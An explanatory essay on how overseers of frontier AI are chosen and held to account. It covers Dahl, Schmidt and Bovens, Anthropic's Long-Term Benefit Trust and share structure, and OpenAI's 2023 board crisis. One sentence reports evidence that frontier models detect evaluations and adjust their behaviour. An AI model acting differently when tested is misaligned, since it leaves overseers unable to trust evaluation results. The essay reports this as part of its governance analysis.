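# Choosing the overseers of advanced AI and holding them to account

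## What makes an oversight body legitimate and accountable

An oversight body for artificial intelligence is a group with a formal role in checking, approving, delaying or stopping the work of AI developers. Its members, the overseers, may be scientists, civil servants, trustees or ordinary citizens. Most plans for such bodies concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because an accident or misuse involving these models could hurt many people who had no say in building them. Some of these bodies already exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a trust whose members choose their own successors, and governments have appointed a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. Others, such as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear materials, have only been proposed.

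Giving a few people the power to hold back a technology raises old questions about legitimacy and accountability. Legitimacy concerns why anyone should accept these people's decisions. Accountability is their duty to explain their conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

### Who guards the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal gave the problem its best-known wording, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" The line comes from a satire on marriage, in which friends advise a husband to lock up his wife under guard and he answers that she will begin her affairs with the guards. Plato, some five hundred years earlier, was more trusting. His *Republic* describes a city ruled by specially trained guardians, and in a discussion of whether they may get drunk, one speaker says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

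The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared the two passages in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), and read Juvenal's as raising the threat of infinite regress. If the guards need guards, then so do the second-level guards, and no society has an unlimited number of them. Hurwicz thought there were ways out. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, have both the honesty and the power to discipline those below them. Voters can remove elected supervisors, which gives those supervisors a reason to keep their subordinates honest. Ambition can also motivate officials to stop corruption. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up the chain, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, so that guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard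 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2.

According to Hurwicz, a circle of guards who watch one another works only if being watched makes them truthful, and it may not if they have grown fond of each other. Voters can punish only the failures they hear about, which is a serious limit in AI oversight because much of the evidence is a trade secret or would be dangerous to publish.

### Dahl's objection to rule by experts

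Plato proposed selecting and training rulers so well that nobody would have to watch them. The modern version of this idea is to leave hard decisions to the people who understand them. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *On Democracy* (1998), called this guardianship and considered it the main rival to democracy. Its advocates can accept that everyone's interests count equally and still deny that ordinary people know how to serve those interests. They point out that we already trust doctors and pilots with our lives.

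Dahl thought the analogy failed in several places. A patient can refuse the treatment a doctor advises, but a state enforces its decisions, with prison if necessary. He quoted the old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He also argued that governing is not a science, because nearly every important policy involves a judgement about how much of one good to give up for another, which technical knowledge can't settle. Even a wise elite would have to stay honest while holding power, and Dahl expected it to turn despotic within a few years or a few generations. He had applied the same argument to nuclear weapons in an essay based on his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, which specified that guardians would need moral knowledge, practical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good together.

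He then asked who picks the first guardians, whether they choose their own successors as members of a club do, and how anyone can remove abusive ones. These practical questions matter even to a reader who rejects the rest of the argument.

The best reply on behalf of expertise is that Dahl denied only that any group deserves complete and final authority over the state, which is much more power than an oversight body has. Democracies routinely give narrower powers to unelected experts, and central banks are the standard example. According to Tony Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, legislatures let independent bankers set monetary policy because elected politicians are always tempted by a short-term stimulus that brings inflation. The bankers publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their posts when their terms come up. Rost, following the former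 central banker Paul Tucker, considers such delegation acceptable when the experts have a clear and limited mandate, work transparently, and face explicit limits on what they may decide.

Whether an AI model can help a novice build a weapon is largely a technical question, and the case for letting experts answer it is strong. How much risk the public should bear in exchange for the model's benefits is the kind of trade-off Dahl had in mind. An overseer who approves or blocks a release is usually deciding both questions at once. Central bankers are also easier to judge, because anyone can compare inflation with their published target. An AI overseer who delays a model can never show that the delay prevented a disaster, and one who approves every model may look wise for years through luck.

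LSE's blog article *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* warns that defending democracy by claiming the public gets more decisions right can backfire, because this defence accepts the critics' measure of success. If a panel of specialists did better on that measure, the argument would favour the panel. The philosopher David Estlund instead denies that superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. He calls the opposite belief the expert/boss fallacy.

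### Two senses of legitimacy, and three sources

Estlund's point concerns normative legitimacy, which is whether people have good reason to accept a body's authority. Sociological legitimacy is whether they do accept it. A body can have one without the other, since most people may accept a board that has no good claim to its power or doubt the legitimacy of one that is well designed.

Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses legitimacy in the sociological sense and argues that good performance does not secure it. His main evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's content decisions and gives written reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures curb arbitrary decisions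 and can justify how Meta moderates speech, but he thinks they cannot justify Meta having that power at all. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because people run into content moderation every day and may never hear of a board that inspects unreleased models. Public acceptance of such a board might not be seriously tested until it had blocked something popular or approved something that went badly wrong.

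Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems. These correspond to Abraham Lincoln's government by the people and for the people. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, or government with the people, which depends on whether the process between input and output is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

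Schmidt also argues that participation, results and procedure do not trade off evenly. Good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation can make up for mediocre results. Good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but corrupt or incompetent procedure discredits both. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Schmidt (2010) was more hopeful that improving any one of the three could strengthen the others. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) takes the later position that procedure is indispensable but cannot substitute for the other two. These claims rest on a reading of European politics, and nobody has measured the trade-offs in AI oversight.

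If Schmidt is right, though, expert bodies for AI must rely mostly on procedure for their legitimacy. Few of them have an electoral mandate, and their results are hard to see. Those results may become even harder to see. Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites evidence that frontier models can detect evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

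### The three parts of accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) set out to give accountability, a term often used vaguely to express good intentions, a narrow meaning that a researcher could check. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Summaries usually shorten this to information, debate and consequences.

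Imagine a board of five people who can delay a developer's new model for ninety days, and a parliamentary committee to which the board answers. Any of the three parts can be missing:

- Information. The board approves a model and sends the committee a one-line notice, keeping the test results and its own reasoning secret. The committee could summon the members, and could even dismiss them, but has no idea what to ask about.
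- Debate. The board posts a long and candid report on its website every year, and no member ever has to appear before anyone. A reader who spots a hole in the testing cannot get an answer. Bovens treats transparency of this kind as a precondition of accountability that falls short of the real thing, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what comes out.
- Consequences. The members turn up, answer everything, and admit that they approved a model before reading the tests. They also serve for life and choose their own successors, and the committee has no say over their budget or their decisions. It can only go home annoyed.

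Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts informal ones, such as the damage to an official's reputation from having to explain a failure on television. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. On this reading, television coverage might be enough to make the third version of the board accountable, which seems too lenient if its members are retired and have no careers to lose.

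Group decisions also raise what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When five people vote in secret, for example, an outsider cannot tell who was careless. A forum can blame the organisation, its chair, every member equally, or each member for their own part. Bovens finds the last option the fairest, but it requires a record of how each member voted.

In his scheme, the imaginary board is the actor when it appears before the committee and the forum when it questions the developer about a model.

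### Capture, and the price of independence

An oversight body is captured when it drifts towards serving those it oversees, or whoever appoints or funds it. Even without bribery, overseers who depend on a company for data, share its assumptions and may want a job there one day can come to see most things its way. Rost describes a similar-looking but arguably worse case, in which a developer writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so there is no outside body to capture.

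The usual way to protect overseers from pressure is to make them independent, with fixed terms, a secure budget, and a rule that they can be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct. That rule stops a minister from sacking an overseer for blocking a popular product, but it also makes it hard to remove one who is lazy, mistaken or already captured.

Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which partly eases the conflict between an overseer's independence and its accountability. Control includes giving orders beforehand, while accountability works through explanation, mostly after the event. A law can therefore forbid ministers to instruct an overseer and still oblige the overseer to explain each decision to parliament. Some conflict remains because accountability needs possible consequences, and whoever can impose them later can hint at them before the overseer decides.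 Bovens observes that officials anticipate disapproval from the forum they answer to and adjust their policies in advance. This is useful if the forum wants better testing, but it also means an overseer may yield to a forum that wants a friend's product approved.

### Five questions for comparing bodies

Most of these problems depend on details that someone has to write into a charter or statute, so we can compare very different bodies by asking the same questions about each.

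1. Who nominates and who appoints the members? The two roles may belong to different people. An appointer who must pick from someone else's shortlist has less power than the title suggests. In a self-perpetuating body, the sitting members fill both roles.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Removal at will makes correction easy and intimidation easy too.
3. Who pays? An annual grant gives the funder a yearly chance to show displeasure, even if the funder has no vote on anything.
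4. What power does the body have? It may only advise, or it may be able to demand documents, delay a release or forbid it. A body with little power needs less guarding, but it also protects the public less.
5. What must it publish, and who decides on redaction, the removal of sensitive material from a document before publication? If the developer decides, the developer also controls much of what any forum can ask about.

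The answers interact. Removal only for cause matters less if terms last a year and the company decides on renewal.

### Attempts at grading

In two papers from April 2026, Rost tries to turn such judgements into explicit criteria. *Cognitive Comparability* lists six conditions for legitimate authority, including legitimacy and accountability, and treats failure on any one as enough to reject a proposal. Rost wrote it with an imaginary superintelligent authority in mind and found structural failures on four of the six. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* replaces pass or fail with four grades and applies them to existing arrangements. The grades for the two conditions that matter here are roughly as follows.

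| Grade | Legitimacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A deliberative legislature authorised the arrangement, with public reasons that people of differing outlooks could accept | Information, debate and judgement all work, before an independent forum that has enforced its findings |
| Adequate | Democratic authorisation, with minor gaps in the public reasons | All three present, with limits of scope or capacity |
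| Strained | Large gaps, such as secret criteria or a contested democratic basis | One or more badly impaired, for instance because information depends on self-reporting |
| Failing | Private actors hold quasi-governmental power without democratic authorisation | One or more absent |

On this scale, Rost gives the frontier companies' voluntary safety commitments a failing grade for both legitimacy and accountability. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, gets "strained" for legitimacy, because ministers created it without legislation, and "adequate" for accountability, partly because it publishes its evaluations and a parliamentary committee scrutinises it. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices gets "adequate" for legitimacy and "strong" for accountability.

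Rost alone devised the criteria and assigned every grade, and says that other raters might disagree and that their disagreement would be useful. The FDA's "strong" grade also shows a problem with the criteria. Rost supports it mainly with the agency's power to extract information from manufacturers, recall their products and withdraw authorisation. In Bovens's terms, that makes the FDA a good forum for judging manufacturers. Those powers are much weaker evidence of how well anyone can hold the FDA itself to account, although Rost does mention congressional hearings. The British institute's grade, by contrast, is based largely on Parliament's scrutiny of the institute. To judge how accountable the overseers themselves are, a reader would need one grade for how well a body holds others to account and another for how well it is held to account.

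## Trustees who choose their successors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors, like the members of the club Dahl worried about. The Trust has five seats, and its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, and no voter or government chose them.

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. Anthropic then spent two years revising the legal design and looking for members. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic called it an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to anyone else.

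### How the trust works

Trustees normally manage property for particular people, such as the children of whoever set up the trust. Delaware law also permits a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is of this kind, and was designed by three lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman. Their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust's aim mirrors the company's mission, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to make the company balance profit against that mission and the interests of the people the company affects.

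Beneficiaries can usually sue a careless trustee. This trust has no beneficiaries, so the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The public cannot sue, although the trust exists largely for its sake.

The trust's important asset is a single Class T share. There were 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. The share pays no dividend and gives no claim on the company's value, but its holder can elect and remove directors. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number rose to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees can elect four of the directors.

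Anthropic states in its filing for the share sale that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also can't fire the chief executive, which is the main topic of NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The board can, so trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to elect directors who also wanted one.

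Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones, much as the directors of a non-profit hospital do. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment but don't need their agreement. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their peers re-evaluate them often, according to Morley and colleagues. This makes a lazy trustee easy to drop if the others are willing to vote against a colleague.

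The trustees depend on Anthropic for information. They may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Anthropic may refuse if complying would expose confidential customer information or if the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit. Anthropic must also warn them before taking certain major steps. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) gives two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure*: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch is neither, so the trustees may learn of an argument over a launch only if they ask or a director tells them.

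### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
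| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment, former California judge | From January 2026; gone by late October |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | Since June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | Since October 2026 |

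Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, by Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Cuéllar had joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) and was still a trustee in July, when Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed the members.

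Two early departures show how hard it is to find trustees who know the field and have no conflicting job. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work on AI policy. Christiano left four months later to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a critical essay by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, reports that both men left and that the trust then had three members.

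The membership has moved away from AI safety. Christiano had spent years on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and Robinson came from an organisation at the centre of effective altruism, a movement that took an early interest in AI risk. The four current trustees come from global health, national security policy, economics and physics, and none made a career in AI safety. Stubbs does also sit on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on security. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

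That criticism is fair, but the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at judging who will stand up to a chief executive. The lack of expertise would matter more in a dispute over whether a model was dangerous. Trustees who couldn't follow the evidence would have to rely on someone to explain it, and the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic.

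The trust has changed a great deal in three years, despite the usual fear that a self-perpetuating body will keep electing people like its existing members. But Shah is the only founding trustee left, and every other current member was elected while Shah was on the trust.

### The founders' share

Anthropic filed its first public registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares the following month. They began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The sale brought in a new centre of power alongside the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

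| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; generally no other vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
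| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trustees do not choose. The founders' single Class F share has enough votes to decide all of these, however many new Class A shares Anthropic sells. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast those votes. If they cannot reach a majority, the votes follow the split among the Class A holders, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Class T share has no expiry date.

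Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The founders are also the company's senior managers, whose decisions the trust exists to check.

### A contested vote

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model and some directors want to hold it back for more testing. When every seat is full, four of the seven directors were chosen by the trustees and three through the founders' share. If each group votes as a block and the trustees' four oppose the release, it fails by four votes to three.

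If one of the board seats filled by the trustees is empty, the vote is three against three. One was empty for months in 2026, after Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May. On 7 October, the trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie, so in the imagined dispute Dario Amodei would cast the deciding vote to release the model, as his own managers had proposed.

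The tie-break does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest. A three-three vote on a motion to dismiss him would leave him in the job.

The wording on the cover of the S-1 allows for this weakness because it gives the trust's directors a majority of the *authorised* seats, not necessarily of the filled ones. If the trustees are slow to fill a vacancy, they can lose their majority among the sitting directors.

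One of the trust's four seats may be harder to fill than the others; thezvi calls it "trickier". If the trustees need the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill it, the founders could influence the board's balance, because Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. By rejecting every candidate, the committee could then keep the seat empty and the board split three to three. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL (2026).

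Even four sitting directors may not vote together. If one sides with the managers, the release passes four to three. The trustees could then remove that director and elect someone else, who might reopen the question, but by then the model could have millions of users. The prospect of removal probably influences directors more than removal itself, since those who want to keep their seats will think about what the trustees would say, provided they believe the trustees are paying attention.

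The directors also have money at stake. Hastings holds stock units covering 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A charitable fund that he set up, whose gains do not enrich him, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the sale, and Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. None of this is unusual for a company director, but in 2023 Anthropic itself listed payment in shares among the things that push directors towards stockholders' interests. The rule against a financial stake protects the trustees' judgement but does not cover the directors, who cast the votes.

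### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This route was open only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for it, with or without the trustees' consent.

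The lawyers called the third route a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. Neither they nor the company gave a percentage, though both said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Stein-Perlman obtained an older certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and reported its contents in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The voting thresholds for changing the trust were the only news in it that he thought was moderately important.

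Anthropic has since rewritten that certificate. The September 2026 version, which loops read, contained no provision for other shareholders to override the trustees. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement. That conclusion fits poorly with the lawyers' account, in which the certificate and the trust agreement used the same amendment procedures. Perhaps the company moved the failsafe when it revised the certificate.

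Commentators also disagree about who holds the power now. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, EIN Presswire's summary of a 2026 law paper, describes a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors fire the trustees. After reading the S-1, thezvi concludes, in a summary that gives no percentage, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Given the voting figures, it is hard to see how outside investors could still use the override alone. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the total vote, and each has about 1.6% more through personal shares, which gives them roughly 61% and everyone else 39%. If the override depends on general votes, investors can't reach a simple majority without the founders, and the founders are about five points short of two-thirds. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters, would explain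 where the missing consent comes from in thezvi's reading.

On that reading, a device that the lawyers presented as protection for investors now mainly gives power to the founders. The trust is supposed to check the company's leaders, but they could remove that check by persuading their own staff. That might not be easy. According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives extra weight to people who may care about the mission, though they are still employees and many of them own stock.

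The Class E shares and the founders' share expire together. Both groups in thezvi's version of the override then lose their special votes, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The board would also divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. The current trustees will begin choosing their successors, who could become much more powerful than the trustees are today.

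### The case for insulation

Anthropic's argument for the trust begins with people who could be harmed by AI but have no contract with the company. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack could not. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic expects those of AI to be unusually large. Company law does little for these outsiders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

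Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit but gives them no incentive to do so. A director who sacrificed profit for safety would still face re-election by stockholders who wanted profit. The company therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, which could vote on directors but had nothing to gain from a higher share price. It expected this stockholder to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme cases, for example by making sure that managers had an incentive to test a model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market.

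The pressures this argument describes have grown. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. A long delay to a major model would make those bills harder to pay. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise is more credible if someone can remove directors who let him break it.

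The argument is weakest where it assumes that trustees with no financial stake will do the job well. Removing the profit motive frees them to pursue the mission but doesn't give them a reason to work hard at it. Concern for their reputations may be enough to keep them alert. Bernanke, for example, would not want to be remembered for missing a second crisis. But their reputations depend on what outsiders know about their work, which is very little.

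### What outsiders can see

Stein-Perlman's doubts about the trust were mostly about its unpublished rules. Anthropic said that the trustees would gain control of the board, but also that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't tell how much power the trustees would have without knowing how large that supermajority must be and who owns enough shares to form it. The version of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also points to a clause that lets the company and large stockholders enforce the trust agreement, though he admits that he doesn't know what it means. Another post on that forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, goes further and attacks the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

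The trustees gained the right to elect a board majority within the four years the company had promised, and they have used it to appoint well-known outsiders such as Narasimhan. This partly answers the criticism, since it is some evidence that the trust is not "powerless". It does not show that the trustees would remove a director against the founders' wishes, which would be a harder test of their power.

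As of 7 October 2026, the trust agreement was still not public, according to loops, and the trust had no duty to make public filings about it. A separate Voting Agreement, mentioned in the certificate, was not public either, and loops could not rule out that it bound the trustees to appoint directors in a particular way. loops thought the company might release both documents during the share sale. The announcement that Liddell was joining the board did not identify who had chosen him, and loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trustees.

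Some of this secrecy is hard to justify. Publishing a trustee's notes on an unreleased model might help a competitor or an attacker, but publishing the percentage of votes needed to abolish the trust would not. In Bovens's terms, the trustees answer to the company, which can question them and take them to court. The public gets almost none of the information it would need to question them.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows that a company-made trust can be more open than Anthropic's. Meta, then called Facebook, picked the four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other original members in 2020, and the board has since led the search for new ones. The company funded the board with an initial $130 million through a trust, so that it could not stop the members' salaries over a decision it disliked. That trust is irrevocable and also governed by Delaware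 law, and the Oversight Board (2026) has posted the agreement, including the amendments of December 2025. A version posted by the Oversight Board (2023) names Meta as the settlor, the party that created the trust, and includes a space for Meta to sign its consent to changes.

Anyone can also compare the board's written reasons with what Meta did next. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but objected that it had no end date, and Meta then set a two-year term. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees could replace most of the company's directors, and outsiders might not learn why.

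### The danger of doing too much

The law paper on Ben & Jerry's starts from a different worry, that self-appointed overseers may use their power badly. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

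Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their investments in Unilever, which lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to go on selling the ice cream, including in the territories that Israel controls. The directors had said that sales in Israel were inconsistent with their mission, but their decision ended up making those sales permanent. The paper finds the same pattern in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and concludes that overseers of this kind "can be worse than useless". It suggests that this risk can explain why Anthropic's designers gave investors a way to fire the trustees.

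Two failures among three companies are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison with Anthropic is loose. The Ben & Jerry's directors could intervene directly in a business decision. Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors who owe legal duties to the company and hear from its managers at every meeting, which makes both a sudden blunder and a rescue by the trustees less likely. The Ben & Jerry's case is relevant to the override because Unilever defeated the directors by going around them. A power to correct reckless overseers can also be used against conscientious ones, and whoever holds it decides which kind they are facing. At Anthropic, if thezvi has read the filing correctly, the founders and their employees would make that judgement.

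## A nonprofit board above a company: OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

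The nonprofit's directors stayed in charge of the whole enterprise. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, they could dismiss the chief executive themselves. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

### Five days in November

The board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was president of the company and chairman of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who owned no shares in OpenAI.

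On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). The evidence for this became public only in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The directors announced the decision the next day and removed Brockman as chairman. Their statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but no example.

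SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Brockman and three senior researchers quit the same day. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who had begun working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

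In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor named the new board: Bret Taylor, a software executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The outgoing directors had the legal power to choose their successors, but they did not choose freely. During the negotiations, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Altman, whom the board had dismissed, was therefore negotiating alongside the head of OpenAI's largest investor over who would supervise him next.

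Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and expressed full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board along with three new directors. Both men overseeing the review owed their seats to the reversal, which is a good reason to read the review's praise for the outcome with caution.

### What the record settles and what it doesn't

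WilmerHale found that the board acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, and nobody has shown that it lacked the power to do so. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require the directors to remove him, and that they moved quickly, without telling important partners in advance, completing an inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns.

Sutskever said much the same under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned the importance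 of first-hand knowledge.

The participants still disagree about how much safety had to do with the dismissal. WilmerHale concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, McCauley testified that Altman told the board three variants of ChatGPT had passed the company's internal safety review when only one had, Courthouse News reported. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, but she described her concerns as entirely about management.

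These accounts can be reconciled, because a director might think the current products are safe and still conclude that she can't supervise safety if the chief executive misreports the tests. The board's one-sentence explanation may therefore have been accurate, as WilmerHale found, but it didn't help employees decide whether to trust the four directors or Altman.

### Silence, or the power to leave

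In *We need to democratize AI*, written within days of the events, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas blamed the board's lack of legitimacy. They took no position on whether Altman deserved to be fired. They objected that four people had made a decision of great public importance without explaining it to the staff or the public. They called for "deliberative accountability", meaning a duty to give reasons, and for citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to hold AI companies to account.

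Good evidence supports their diagnosis. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling the staff that her complaints had helped bring it about. The directors had 52 pages of material and a witness the staff respected, but the staff saw neither. The Friday afternoon announcement also deprived employees of the time and space to absorb the change, according to Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar quoted by Fortune (2023).

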